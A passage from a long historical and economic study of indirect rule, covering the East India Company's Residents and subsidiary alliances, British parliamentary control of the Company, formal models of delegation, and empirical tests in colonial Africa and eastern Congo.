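The loss soon affected the Company, which by Muir's account was close to bankruptcy in 1770. It had fought an expensive war against Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore in the south, and Bengal had to pay for it because Madras could not. The Company also owed the British government £400,000 a year. The directors believed that Reza Khan and his subordinates were keeping money that belonged to the Company, and in 1772 they told Hastings, the new governor, to "stand forth as diwan" and collect the revenue through the Company's own officials.

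The directors wanted more revenue and did not ask for a new government. Hastings went further because he thought bad administration caused the poor returns and that changing the tax collectors alone would not fix it. He moved the revenue offices from Murshidabad to Calcutta, fixed each district's payment for five years and required landholders to give peasants written contracts. He also set up district courts and two courts of appeal, with Indian judges under British supervision. Much of this work legally belonged to the nawab, but Hastings took it over and left him his title and an allowance.

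He did so with a service he distrusted. In March 1772 he wrote that the young men supervising the districts were "the sovereigns of the country". The Company renamed them collectors but still let them trade, because it would not pay them enough to stop. The directors had Reza Khan arrested and tried for embezzlement, but he was acquitted. *Muhammad Reza Khan, Naib Nazim and Naib Diwan of Bengal, 1756-1775* (Khan, 1966) reports that he returned to Murshidabad in 1775 as the nawab's deputy. The British did not abolish that post until 1790, so the change from indirect to direct rule in Bengal took nearly twenty years.

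It also meant that British officials now had to explain why a trading firm should govern millions of Indians. They claimed to be restoring an "ancient constitution" that they said they had found in the remains of the Mughal Empire (Travers 2007). Clive had used the office of diwan in much the same way.

### Armies that rulers paid for

The Company continued to work through Indian rulers outside Bengal and its other provinces. Its main instrument was the subsidiary alliance, a treaty under which a ruler paid for Company troops and gave up his own foreign policy. The 1765 treaty with Awadh was an early version. The Company returned most of the defeated state to its ruler, promised to help defend it and charged him for any troops he used. Hastings made a closer arrangement with Awadh in 1773, which Muir regards as the model for the later treaties. Hastings hoped that a strong but dependent Awadh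 would be a barrier between Bengal and the Marathas, a confederacy of warrior states in western and central India.

Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, turned these bargains into a system. He began in 1798 with Hyderabad, the largest state in the south, whose ruler, the Nizam, agreed to dismiss his French-officered battalions and pay about 2.4 million rupees a year for 6,000 Company soldiers. In 1800 the Nizam gave up territory in place of the annual payment, and the taxes from that land went to the Company permanently. The Peshwa of Poona, the leading Maratha minister, accepted similar terms in 1802 after a rival drove him from his capital. Sindhia, another Maratha ruler, made such an alliance in 1817, and the Raja of Nagpur did so in 1818.

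Each step made the next harder to refuse. A ruler who had disbanded his best troops needed the Company's to put down a revolt or deter a neighbour, but he could not use them against the Company, which commanded them. Dismissing them would break the treaty, and if he fell behind with the payments, the Company could demand land instead. Awadh gave up about half its territory on these terms in 1801, which left its ruler with less income and just as dependent on the Company. The 1799 treaty with Mysore went further and allowed the Company to take over the administration if it thought the payments were at risk.

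The arrangement appealed to the Company because someone else paid for its army. In return, a prince with a weak claim to the throne or a dangerous neighbour could get the support of an army that his rivals could seldom defeat, as Mir Jafar had at Plassey, but he could not later change his mind about the arrangement.

### The Residents, 1798–1818

The Company posted a Resident at each allied court, usually with troops stationed nearby. *Empire of Influence* (Wilkinson, 2023) studies these men and their dealings with Indian courts from 1798 to 1818. It shows how they built the Company's supremacy through intelligence, violence, gifts and patronage. Wilkinson describes that supremacy as "contingent and fragmentary", correcting an older impression that the Company simply imposed control after its victories.

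Residents arrived at Indian courts in the 1770s, when the Company still aimed to preserve a balance between the Indian states. According to Wilkinson in *A Time of Trouble*, the book's first chapter, Wellesley replaced that aim with the idea that the Company should be the final judge of disputes throughout the subcontinent. By 1818, British officials no longer debated whether they could intervene in an allied kingdom, only how far. In 1929, the government was still citing precedents from the two decades up to 1818.

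A Resident's authority varied widely from court to court. *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web?* (2019), an earlier article by Wilkinson, notes that the Residents with Sindhia and at Nagpur were essentially ambassadors before those rulers made subsidiary alliances. At Delhi, which the Company occupied in 1803, the Resident governed in the name of the Mughal emperor.

Whatever control a Resident had depended on soldiers. In *Warfare and 'Wanton Provocations'*, Wilkinson finds that Residents generally preferred intimidation to compromise. They tried to get command of the subsidiary forces and panicked when these were too small or mutinied. The governor-general's council in Calcutta told them to be conciliatory and worried that brutal punishments would discredit the Company's claim to be more civilised than the governments it supervised. Some Residents thought such scruples were impractical. Mountstuart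 Elphinstone, the Resident at Poona, argued that the faults of Indian rulers repeatedly created situations "where we are forced to interfere".

### Letters, rumours and gifts

A Resident had to know whether a ruler was secretly writing to a rival, hiring soldiers or preparing for war, since any of these could break the treaty. Checking this information was harder than collecting it. Wilkinson's chapter *Negotiating the Disinformation Order* describes Residents who feared forged letters and devised elaborate ways to detect them. They also distrusted rumours but could not always ignore them, especially when people in the streets were talking about the Company's brutality.

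Thomas Sydenham, the Resident at Hyderabad, faced one such rumour in 1808. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empire of Influence*, the Nizam suddenly refused an invitation to a party he had seemed eager to attend, because he had heard that the Company meant to depose him in favour of his brother. Sydenham would look more suspicious if he pressed the Nizam to come, but letting the matter drop would appear to confirm the story. He eventually responded through indirect channels, making fun of the Nizam's fears.

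Rulers could turn the same uncertainty to their own use. In 1816, the nawab at Lucknow, the capital of Awadh, asked the governor-general for a dead relative's property at Fyzabad. The governor-general refused, but the nawab celebrated in public as though he had agreed, and soon the whole city believed that the nawab had won. Richard Strachey, the Resident, knew what the letter said, but this did little to help him, because the Company's treaty control over the nawab's foreign policy did not extend to what his subjects believed about it.

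Gifts marked rank at these courts. A superior gave robes of honour and an inferior offered coins, so an exchange showed everyone present who ranked higher. Residents took part, and their spending on ceremony and display caused recurring disputes with Calcutta. A modest establishment could make the Company look weak at court, but officials in Calcutta remembered the fortunes that men had made from presents in Bengal. Residents also used patronage, which was less visible. They cultivated ministers and courtiers, who might get the Company's support against their rivals and in return supplied information or argued the Company's case to the ruler. According to Wilkinson, some opponents of a Resident changed sides when it benefited them, and some supporters later rebelled.

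### The secretaries

Much of this work depended on the Resident's munshi, an Indian secretary trained in Persian, the language of diplomacy. He translated and drafted letters, advised on etiquette and arranged meetings. When Elphinstone arrived at Nagpur in 1804, a munshi arranged his first audience with the raja. Munshis also had friends and relatives who worked at other courts. In 1799, William Palmer's munshi at Poona learned from one of them that the Peshwa and Sindhia were allegedly planning to attack Hyderabad and join Mysore against the British.

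A Resident who relied heavily on his munshi risked appearing to be led by him, but one who kept his munshi at a distance might misjudge the court. Some partnerships lasted decades; John Baillie, the Resident at Lucknow, had the same munshi for thirty years. Officials in Calcutta worried that they could not tell whether the Resident or the munshi was conducting the Company's business. They suspected munshis of taking bribes and dismissed some for corruption. Courtiers also resented munshis. Wilkinson concludes that Residents and munshis both had to work between two political worlds, but the munshi usually suffered more when something went wrong.

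The agency problem therefore began inside the Company, with its own Residents. Calcutta depended on a Resident's letters for most of what it knew about a court, and Wilkinson finds that Residents sometimes misrepresented their actions to protect their authority. Residents complained in turn, because Calcutta often failed to answer when they asked for instructions. A Resident who got no answer had to act first and justify himself afterwards, which gave him a reason to make his actions look better than they were.

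Wilkinson works largely from the Residents' own letters and papers. Residents writing to their employers may have exaggerated how difficult a court was, to explain a failure or make a success look greater. The finding that control was contested still seems sound, because the disputes recur at several courts and in letters from people on different sides. But an Indian ruler could embarrass a Resident, delay him or even get him replaced without regaining control of his own army or foreign policy.

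### The Company in London

Although the Company was the dominant power in India, in Britain it was a corporation that had to lobby the government, which could alter or end its charter. Twenty-four directors ran it from London. Shareholders elected them each year and could overrule them at general meetings, where anyone with £500 of stock had a vote. Wealthy shareholders divided their stock among friends before an election to multiply their votes. Clive did this on a large scale in the 1760s while fighting for control of the board.

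The Company and the state had long depended on each other. By the 1740s the Company had lent the government £4.2 million, and customs duty on its tea raised large sums. Dozens of members of Parliament held its stock, and some were directors. After Plassey, men who had made fortunes in Bengal bought their way into the Commons too. Bolts complained that these men came home and used "borough or East-India stock influence" to protect themselves from justice. By borough influence he meant seats in small constituencies that a rich man could in effect buy.

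This influence did not make Parliament obedient. When news of the 1765 grant reached London, shareholders expected enormous profits. According to *The Supreme Court in Conflict*, they raised the dividend to 12.5 per cent in May 1767, and Parliament capped it at 10 per cent within weeks. Lord Chatham, the prime minister, thought that the Company had no right to rule territory and that sovereignty belonged to the Crown. But Parliament settled for money, and the Company kept Bengal for the time being in return for paying the government £400,000 a year, which Muir calls "a share of the plunder". The bargain gave ministers a reason to want high revenues from Bengal and little reason to ask how the Company's men collected them.

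The Company's finances collapsed in 1772. In June a London banker, Alexander Fordyce, fled to France to escape his debts, and the failure of his bank set off a credit crisis in Britain and Amsterdam. The Company was already short of cash. It had warehouses full of unsold tea, and its employees in Bengal had been sending their fortunes home through bills that it had to pay in London. It had also raised its dividend back to 12.5 per cent the year before. When the Bank of England refused to lend it more, the Company asked the government for help.

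### The Acts of 1773 and 1784

Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and limited its dividend to 6 per cent until it had repaid the loan. In return, Parliament imposed the Regulating Act the same year. The Company protested that the Act violated its charter, and the City of London petitioned against it, but the Company needed the loan and could not refuse.

The Act changed the Company at both ends:

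- In London, directors now served four-year terms, and a shareholder needed £1,000 of stock, held for a year, to vote. This made it harder to capture the board by splitting stock before an election.
- The directors had to show ministers the letters from India on revenue, government and war.
- In Bengal, a governor-general and four councillors, all named in the Act, took charge and received some authority over Madras and Bombay.
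- The Crown appointed judges to a new Supreme Court in Calcutta.
- The Act banned Company officials from taking presents, and the governor-general, councillors and judges from private trade. In return it gave them very large salaries, £25,000 a year in the governor-general's case.

Parliament had placed its own nominees inside the Company's government, but it had given the governor-general only one vote in five. Three of the four councillors opposed Hastings from the start and outvoted him until one of them died in 1776. Muir blames them for grave mistakes, though he admired Hastings and was hardly neutral. The Act also let ministers read the Company's letters but gave them no clear power to change its orders.

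Charles James Fox tried to supply that power in 1783. His India bill would have transferred the Company's government and appointments to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against it as an attack on chartered property, and others feared that Fox's party would gain control of all the jobs in India. The bill passed the Commons, but George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy, and the Lords rejected it. The king dismissed the ministry and appointed William Pitt, and much of the Company interest supported Pitt in the 1784 election.

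Pitt's India Act of 1784 was a compromise the directors could accept. A new Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, could read all the Company's papers on government and revenue, and could amend its orders to India. It could also send secret instructions on war and diplomacy through a committee of at most three directors, who had to forward them without telling the rest. Shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved. The directors kept control of the Company's trade and most of the appointments, which were worth a great deal to their families and friends.

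The Company's lobbying had therefore saved its commerce and patronage but not its independence. It had helped defeat one bill in 1783 and soften another in 1784. But it could not control Parliament as it had controlled the nawabs, because it commanded no troops in London, it needed the state's credit and navy, and ministers could change its constitution by an ordinary vote.

Ministers struggled to control the Company's men in India. The 1784 Act declared schemes of conquest repugnant to the wish and honour of the nation and restricted the governor-general's power to start wars. But a letter to Calcutta took about six months, so ministers often learned of a war when it was well under way. Wellesley fought Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas from 1803, presenting both wars as defensive, and ran up debts that alarmed the directors. London replaced him in 1805 and disowned his policy for a time.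 But many of the Residents had learned their work under him and kept pressing for the same kind of control at the courts where he had left them.

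## Why would a dominant power govern through others?

In 1765 Clive left the collection of Bengal's taxes to Reza Khan, and in 1772 the East India Company's directors took it away from him because they thought he was keeping too much. Each decision involved a guess about whether the Company would net more with him or without him. Economists and political scientists have built theories of indirect rule on such comparisons. Researchers have since tested parts of these theories using colonial records from Africa and villagers' memories of armed groups in Congo.

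### The comparison

Under direct rule, the dominant power is left with:

R_d − c_d − L

R_d is the revenue that the dominant power's own officials can raise, and c_d is what those officials cost. L is what resistance to removing the local ruler would cost, whether through a revolt by his followers or a garrison to prevent one.

Under indirect rule, it is left with:

(1 − s)R_i − c_i

Under indirect rule, an intermediary raises revenue R_i and keeps a share s of it, while the dominant power spends c_i on supervising him. Indirect rule pays better when the remainder, (1 − s)R_i − c_i, is larger than the net revenue from direct rule.

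Revenue can include labour, recruits or an absence of trouble. The share s includes whatever the intermediary takes without permission, so the dominant power may not know how large s is. The share also includes money he spends on governing, such as the part of Kano's tax that paid for judges and roads.

A dominant power can supervise through Residents, tours and checks on accounts. People with grievances can do some of this supervision at little cost. *Empires of Blood and Ruin*, an Emory University dissertation on the East India Company, describes how the Company adopted the Mughal practice of receiving petitions and used it to monitor its officials and intermediaries for corruption.

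### An invented example

Suppose an empire has just conquered a province. The empire's officials do not know who farms what, so they could raise only 80 a year in tax, at a cost of 45. The province's own ruler could raise 90, because his headmen know every village. He would keep 40 per cent of that, or 36, and supervising him would cost 10. The empire would net 44 through him and 35 without him, so it leaves him in office.

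Some years later, the empire has a census, maps and officials who speak the language. They could now raise 90 at a cost of 30, leaving 60. The empire would do better to remove the ruler, unless people resisted. If resistance cost 20 a year, direct rule would leave only 40, and indirect rule would again be better.

| Situation | Direct rule | Indirect rule |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the conquest | 80 − 45 = 35 | 90 − 36 − 10 = 44 |
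| Once the empire knows the province | 90 − 30 = 60 | 90 − 36 − 10 = 44 |
| The same, with resistance costing 20 | 90 − 30 − 20 = 40 | 90 − 36 − 10 = 44 |

On the same numbers, the ruler could keep up to half the revenue just after the conquest before the empire would do better without him. Once the empire knows the province, he could keep only about 22 per cent, or about 44 per cent if his followers would make trouble costing 20 a year. The ruler therefore has good reason to hide what he knows about the villages and to stay on good terms with anyone who might fight for him.

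The choice also depends on how long the resistance would last. A garrison costs money every year, but a revolt might happen only once. If removing the ruler led to a single revolt costing 20, direct rule would bring in 40 in the first year and 60 each year after. Over two years it would bring in 100, against 88 under indirect rule. A government that planned ahead would remove the ruler, while a governor due to go home in a few months might leave that to his successor.

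Real governments did not have these numbers. Before removing a local ruler, a dominant power can only estimate what its own officials would collect, and much of its information comes from that ruler.

### How organised the weaker side already is

In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, Gerring and colleagues expect more indirect rule where the weaker unit is already centralised. They describe the influence of this centralisation as very persistent, and look for it both in the age of imperialism and among the regions of present-day states.

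Part of the reason for this expectation is that a centralised government can usually raise more revenue for its overlord and is cheaper to supervise. In Kano, a Resident could influence the whole emirate by persuading the emir. Where each village governed itself, he would have had to bargain with hundreds of groups of elders, none of which could commit the others. Removing a king is also likely to provoke more resistance than removing a village elder, because a king has soldiers, courtiers and relatives who stand to lose their positions.

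But a strong king can also demand a larger share, and he can use his organisation against the dominant power, as Mir Kasim did in Bengal. So a centralised government makes an intermediary both more useful and more dangerous. Gerring and colleagues expect the usefulness to outweigh the danger in most cases, but this has to be tested against evidence.

### What honesty costs

An intermediary who knows more than the dominant power can be bribed to hide what he knows. Suppose a village could pay 100 in tax, but only the villagers and their chief know this. If the chief reports that it can pay 60, the villagers save 40 and can give him part of that. To get an honest report, the dominant power has to make honesty worth more to the chief than the bribe.

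The economist Jean Tirole modelled collusion within organisations in 1986, and *On the Origins of Direct Rule* applies his model to chiefs. The dominant power has to give the chief a larger share to stop him colluding with the villagers. If it is reasonably well informed itself, it may prefer to deal with the villagers directly, even though the chief still knows more. It will collect a little less but save the cost of paying the chief.

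### Control by threat

A dominant power can also threaten its intermediary. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models a government that relies on a local authority to prevent disturbances such as riots, raids or tax evasion. In each period, the government either leaves the task to the authority or intervenes by force. If it leaves the task to the authority, the authority chooses whether to make an effort. The government can see how bad the disturbances are, but not whether the authority tried to prevent them. Serious disturbances are more likely when the authority makes no effort, but they sometimes happen even when it does, so the government cannot distinguish neglect from bad luck.

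Under the model's assumptions, both sides are better off when the authority makes an effort than when the government intervenes, but the government would rather intervene than rely on an idle authority. If the two dealt with each other only once, the authority would do nothing, and the government, expecting this, would intervene with as little force as it could. When they deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of punishment can persuade the authority to make an effort.

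Suppose that a chief's effort to prevent serious revolts reduces his welfare by 5 units a year and lowers the yearly chance of a revolt from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. If every serious revolt brings a punitive expedition, the expedition must reduce his welfare by at least 25 units to make the effort worthwhile, because 20 per cent of 25 is 5. Even a chief who does everything asked of him will suffer an expedition in about one year in ten. The government cannot excuse him for bad luck, because an idle chief would also claim to have been unlucky.

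For this reason, Padró i Miquel and Yared conclude that repeated interventions, though a burden on the government, are part of its best available policy and don't show that the policy has failed. The government also uses more force than it needs to stop the disturbance. A curfew in a few neighbourhoods might be enough to end a riot. Extending it to the whole region and destroying some property does little more to stop the riot, but is meant to hurt the local authority. These wider measures also burden the government.

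The government therefore needs a reason to carry out its threat. If it could bind itself in advance, it would make every intervention permanent, because that would frighten the authority most. But it cannot, because it would later prefer to stop paying for the extra force. In the model, the government punishes for a time because the authority would otherwise stop making an effort, then withdraws and relies on the authority again. The more violent the intervention, the sooner cooperation must resume for the intervention to be worthwhile to the government. Beyond a certain level, more violence makes the punishment as a whole lighter, because it has to end so much sooner.

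The model predicts more violent interventions when disturbances do the government more harm, when force is less burdensome for the government, or when effort is more burdensome for the local authority, as it might be if the authority has to confront powerful local factions. Only an increase in the burden on the local authority also makes interventions more frequent. Padró i Miquel and Yared illustrate the model with the early Roman Empire, the Chechen wars and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but these cases are not a statistical test.

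The colonial cases only partly fit the model. In the model's basic form, the government can hurt the local authority but cannot replace it, whereas the Company and Lugard repeatedly replaced rulers. Where a rival claimant existed, deposing a ruler was often easier than devastating his territory. The model applies better to places like the North West Frontier, where no single leader could answer for the tribes. In either case, supervision involves fighting occasional wars as well as paying salaries.

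### How discontent can push either way

Researchers have disagreed about how popular discontent affects the choice between direct and indirect rule. Some have argued that dominant powers rule directly when mass resistance is very likely, and others that they do so when it is very unlikely. Broman (2023), in *Indirect rule and mass threat*, argues that both can be right. In his formal model, the dominant power faces two dilemmas with opposing effects, so either a high or a low chance of revolt can lead to direct rule.

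The comparison above suggests how this could happen. If people are quiet, an intermediary's ability to calm them is worth little and few will fight to keep him, so the dominant power can remove him and keep his share for itself. If people are close to revolt, he may be unable to collect much or may join the rebels, and the dominant power has to send soldiers and officials anyway. He is most useful when people are discontented enough to need calming but still listen to him.

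Broman also argues that other changes may encourage direct rule on one of the two routes and discourage it on the other. This makes the theory harder to test. If a historian found that unrest preceded direct rule in one province and indirect rule in another, this would not refute the theory. The historian would need independent evidence of which situation each province was in.

The danger of resistance also depends on whom people resent. In Garfias and Sellars's (2017) study of colonial Mexico, both local elites and ordinary people might rebel. Spain first controlled the country through encomiendas, grants that gave their holders, usually Spanish conquerors, the right to take taxes and labour from a local population. The Crown could keep more of the revenue by ending these grants, but it risked a revolt by the holders and had to keep order without them. Garfias and Sellars connect the move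 to direct rule in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to changes in population size, which affected how dangerous a revolt would be.

An unpopular intermediary may have few defenders, and removing him could even win the dominant power some support. But governments can underestimate how many people will defend local rulers. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Mobutu Sese Seko, the military ruler of Congo, issued decrees to abolish the authority of customary chiefs. According to *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, resistance was so widespread that he gave up.

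### A test in British and French Africa

If Gerring and colleagues are right, colonial governments should have used fewer of their own officials in places that had centralised states before conquest. *Continuity or Change?* tests this with maps of 408 colonial districts, 294 in eight British colonies and 114 in French West Africa. Using data collected by the anthropologist George Murdock, Müller-Crepon scored how centralised the government of each district's people had been, from 0 (no central institutions) to 3 (the most centralised states).

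District size served as a measure of administrative effort, since a government that divides a colony into large districts spreads its officers thinly. In the British colonies, districts were about 14 per cent larger for each additional level of centralisation, after allowing for population density, climate, soil and distance from the coast. At that rate, a district in a former kingdom at the top of the scale would be about 50 per cent larger than a similar one among people at the bottom. French districts showed no such pattern and, if anything, were smaller in centralised areas.

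Murdock's scores are rough, so Müller-Crepon also used a simpler measure, whether a district had contained the capital of an African state in 1885. In the British colonies, districts that had contained one were about 65 per cent larger than the others. There was again no clear difference in the French colonies.

The contrast between Britain and France might arise because they conquered different kinds of places. To address this, Müller-Crepon compared land on either side of two borders, between Nigeria and Dahomey (now Benin) and between the Gold Coast (now Ghana) and Côte d'Ivoire. Both borders run inland from the coast and resulted from a race between the two empires into the interior, so which empire a kingdom fell under was partly an accident. The effect of centralisation on district size dropped by about 30 per cent per level from the British to the French side. The difference is not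 statistically significant very close to the border, and appears clearly only when the comparison includes land up to roughly 150 or 200 kilometres away, where the two sides may also differ in other ways.

Data on the number of officials support the same conclusion, but more weakly. In 34 provinces and districts of Nigeria and Uganda, there were on average about 15 European administrators per million people, and each additional level of centralisation was associated with 2.4 fewer per million. The relationship becomes much weaker and statistically insignificant when the analysis controls for climate and terrain, and 34 cases are too few to conclude much from.

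The British also gave more power to the rulers of centralised areas. In Nigeria, the government graded chiefs and tended to give higher grades to those in centralised districts. Across Nigeria, the Gold Coast, Uganda and Nyasaland (now Malawi), native treasuries raised roughly a fifth to a quarter more revenue per person for each additional level of centralisation. This result may describe Nigeria better than British Africa as a whole, because well over half of the districts compared were Nigerian, and without them the result disappears once the analysis accounts for all the other differences between districts.

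Delegation is a more likely explanation for the large districts than government neglect, because the chiefs there also had higher grades, which neglect would not explain. A large district alone does not prove that the local ruler governed well or had much freedom.

The results support Gerring and colleagues' argument for the British colonies but not as a general law, since France found similar kingdoms in West Africa and did not use them in the same way. Müller-Crepon offers three reasons for the difference: France had a centralised administrative plan for its colonies, its officials held a republican ideology that aimed to transform the societies they ruled, and it had more administrative resources. The greater resources fit the comparison easily, because they make direct rule more practical. The ideology is harder to fit, because an official who objects to kings in principle may remove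 one even when this loses money.

Even the British removed many of the rulers they found. In a typical year before colonisation, about 10 per cent of the rulers in Müller-Crepon's data died or lost their thrones. In the first year of British rule the figure was 35 per cent, and in the first year of French rule it was almost 50 per cent. Yet most of the ruling lines under the British lasted until independence. As at Kano, the British needed the office and the people who obeyed it, but they could often find a more cooperative ruler.

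### A test in Congolese villages

Colonial records seldom show how a government divided its tasks with each chief, or how this changed from year to year. Henn, Marchais and colleagues (2024) collected such information for *On the Origins of Direct Rule* by interviewing people in 106 villages in North Kivu. Hundreds of armed groups have operated in this eastern Congolese province since the 1990s. The researchers recorded 249 episodes in which one of 41 armed groups controlled a village for at least a month, with an average length of about four years. Most of the groups were local militias or forces with foreign backing, but 47 episodes involved the Congolese army or police.

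The groups had guns and could have ignored the chiefs, but they often delegated tasks to them. At the start of 68 per cent of episodes, the chief organised the collection of the head tax, a fixed tax on each person. He held public meetings to win support for the group in 25 per cent, ran the village administration in about a quarter, administered justice in 23 per cent and recruited fighters in 16 per cent.

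Direct and indirect rule often existed side by side. In the neighbouring province of South Kivu, the Mayi-Mayi Padiri militia posted soldiers at every mine to collect taxes for its headquarters but usually left household taxes to the chiefs. This division fits the comparison well, since soldiers can count what leaves a mine but need local knowledge to judge what a family can afford.

To find out whether stronger chiefs got more to do, the researchers asked villagers and local experts about each chief and combined the answers into an index of his power. The index covered whether he had taken office by customary rules, how well he managed and persuaded people, and whether villagers believed he could control the rain, protect them from theft or heal the sick. The researchers then compared villages in the first year of each episode, allowing for differences between armed groups and between years.

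More powerful chiefs had a larger role relative to the armed group, especially in justice and village administration. They also did more to win support for the group. But their power made no clear difference to taxation or recruitment. Most groups used both strong and weak chiefs to collect the head tax.

Villagers might have remembered a chief as powerful because an armed group had relied on him. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of the chief's power predicted from facts that are harder to misremember, such as whether he was related to his predecessor and whether he was the customary owner of the land. The overall relationship became stronger. These comparisons use only about 100 episodes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

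Chiefs also had a larger role when they shared the ethnicity of most of the villagers, and a smaller one when they shared the ethnicity of most of the fighters. The groups therefore seem to have relied on chiefs for their standing among the villagers, which the groups lacked. If they had mainly wanted loyal chiefs, they would probably have given more work to those of their own ethnicity.

Henn and colleagues then followed each group through its years in the same village. Tax collection by chiefs rose slightly, but the groups added their own taxes on roads, markets and mills. The groups also gradually took over administering justice. The chiefs' campaigns on the groups' behalf declined sharply, and the groups did not run more of their own to replace them.

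The researchers think that the groups were learning how to govern and that the chiefs' early campaigns had helped the groups gain acceptance. On this account, direct rule was raising more revenue and provoking less resistance. But the researchers did not measure each year how legitimate villagers considered a group, so the campaigns might have declined because they had worked or because a group no longer cared what villagers thought. The figures for later years also come only from groups that had kept control of a village, and these groups may always have been more likely to build an administration.

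### From villages to empires

The Congo study gives good reason to think that a ruler with overwhelming force will still delegate when a local leader has influence that force cannot supply. It compares the same armed group in different villages, which removes much of the effect of ideology or general style of rule. Historians can seldom do this when they compare Britain with France, or Nigeria with Senegal. The study also shows that delegation can be a step toward direct rule, which a map from a single date cannot show.

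The study cannot show that empires generally followed the same path. Villagers were recalling events from up to 25 years earlier. The researchers used timelines of local events to help with dates and checked accounts against one another, but some errors must remain. They also chose villages that had mines or grew cash crops, where groups had more to gain from taxing trade themselves than in poorer places.

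The armed groups were much closer to the people they ruled than most colonial governments. Many had local roots, and their fighters were in or near the village. Within a few years, a group could learn which trader was rich and which road he used to move his goods. Colonial officers often moved on before they had learned as much, as in Kano, and their replacements had to start again.

A village chief also could not resist as an emir could. He had influence over a few hundred or a few thousand people, but no treasury, ministers or network of officials who would lose their posts if he fell. In the invented example, the empire removes the ruler once it knows the province, unless resistance would cost it more than 16 a year. Few of these chiefs could have imposed a comparable cost on an armed group. The emirs of Northern Nigeria might have been able to impose one on the British, at least in the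 early years. Most emirs were still on their thrones, each with a British Resident, when Nigeria became independent in 1960.

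## Was indirect rule cheap?

In the late 1930s, about 3,000 European administrators governed nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies. In a 1980 article, Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian and former colonial officer, called the British among them the "thin white line". Numbers like these are much of the reason indirect rule is thought to have been cheap. But a colony could cost the British taxpayer nothing and still strain its own treasury. It could also save money by placing other burdens on the people it governed.

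### Administrators per head

In *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, Richens (2009) counted the provincial and district officers serving in 33 colonies around 1937. The count leaves out headquarters staff and the staff of technical departments such as railways and medicine.

| Colony or group | Africans per European administrator |
|---|---|
| Niger (French) | 203,000 |
| Nigeria (British) | 56,400 |
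| Uganda (British) | 44,100 |
| All British colonies | 37,400 |
| All French colonies | 25,200 |
| Northern Rhodesia (British) | 12,600 |
| French Congo | 5,800 |

On average, British colonies had fewer administrators for their population than French ones, as one would expect if the British relied more on chiefs. But the differences within each empire were much larger. Richens finds that colonies with more revenue per head tended to have more administrators. So did colonies with more European settlers and wage workers, where governments had often taken land or pushed Africans into paid work. After accounting for such factors, neither the ruling empire nor whether a colony's people had lived in centralised states before the conquest made a clear difference. Müller-Crepon did find that centralisation mattered under the British, but he compared districts, and a single figure for each colony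 can't show the differences inside it.

Nigeria had large differences of this kind. In 1938 there were about 64,000 people per administrator in the north and 45,000 in the south, where fewer rulers had an organised government like an emir's. Staffing the north at the southern rate would have taken about 265 administrators instead of 187. The emirs probably saved the British some staff, although the south was also richer and could afford more officers.

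Directly ruled British India had even fewer senior officers per subject. The Indian Civil Service, which supplied most of the heads of districts, had little more than a thousand members in the 1930s for about 250 million people, and many of them were Indian. They could manage because a very large number of Indian subordinates, employed by the government, collected the revenue and heard most cases. The ratio of senior officers to subjects therefore indicates roughly how much work local people did, but not whether they did it as chiefs or as employees.

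### The British taxpayer

Britain expected its colonies to cover their own costs. *Taxing colonial Africa* (Gardner 2012) describes this as one of several ways the government kept the cost of expansion off its own Treasury. Northern Nigeria at first failed to cover its costs. *African states and development in historical perspective* (Cogneau, Dupraz and Mesplé-Somps 2018) assembles the accounts of four British and nine French colonies in West Africa from 1900 to independence. Before the First World War, British grants made up most of Northern Nigeria's revenue, while the other three British colonies and the south of Nigeria received none.

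Britain united the north with the south in 1914 mainly to end this expense, according to Richens. Southern Nigeria had a healthy trade and the north was nearly bankrupt, so after 1914 southern revenue, instead of British taxpayers' money, helped to pay for governing the emirates.

A European government could refuse to subsidise a colony whether it ruled directly or indirectly. France did so without Lugard's system. Until the Second World War, its West African colonies on average paid the French government more than they received from it, excluding French military spending there. Subsidies rose in both empires after 1945. They covered more than 30 per cent of public spending in French West Africa in one year, 1952, but stayed below 10 per cent in the British colonies.

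Staffing ratios also leave out soldiers. Until the 1920s, Nigeria had more Europeans in its army than in its provincial administration. The colonies paid for their own armies. *Colonial taxation and government spending in British Africa, 1880-1940* (Frankema 2010) finds that the military took about 14 per cent of colonial budgets in British Africa before the First World War and 6 per cent in 1925. British taxpayers paid for the navy and the home army, which protected the colonies from rival powers, but how much of that cost to attribute to Africa is a matter of judgement.

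In *The Colonial Sediment*, Ruth First argues that indirect rule saved soldiers as well as money, because it offered the emirs a settlement they could accept without dishonour. This is plausible for the years after 1903. But Kano and Sokoto accepted it only after British troops had defeated them, and the annual budgets of later decades do not include the cost of those wars.

### The colonial treasury

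European officials were expensive by local standards. In 1937, a British senior clerk in the public works department of Nyasaland earned £480 a year, about 90 times the annual wage of a local labourer. Frankema calculates that it took the six-shilling head tax of 1,600 Africans to cover that salary. Pay took almost 60 per cent of the colony's budget. Across eight British colonies, pensions rose from about 2 per cent of spending before the First World War to 7 per cent in 1938.

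With salaries like these, a governor had good reason to leave work to chiefs. But the saving from the north's thinner staff was modest. If each had earned twice as much as that Nyasaland clerk, the 78 extra administrators would have cost about £75,000 a year, around a third of the annual income of Kano's native treasury alone. This rough estimate compares the north only with the south, where the British also ruled through chiefs. Replacing all the emirs' judges and headmen with Europeans would have cost far more, but the government could have hired local people for most of these jobs, as the British did in India.

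Chiefs also cost money, but their pay appeared in the native treasuries' accounts, not the colonial government's. According to Cogneau and colleagues, administration accounted for 22 per cent of native treasury spending in Nigeria in the late 1940s, 29 per cent in the Gold Coast and 59 per cent in Sierra Leone. Bolt and Gardner, in *How Africans Shaped British Colonial Institutions*, give two extreme cases from the same period. The council of North Kavirondo in Kenya spent 9 per cent of its budget on administration, mainly salaries for chiefs and councillors, and 30 per cent on schools. Mlange, in Nyasaland, spent 47 per cent on administration, and its District Commissioner wrote that this did not "leave much" for anything else.

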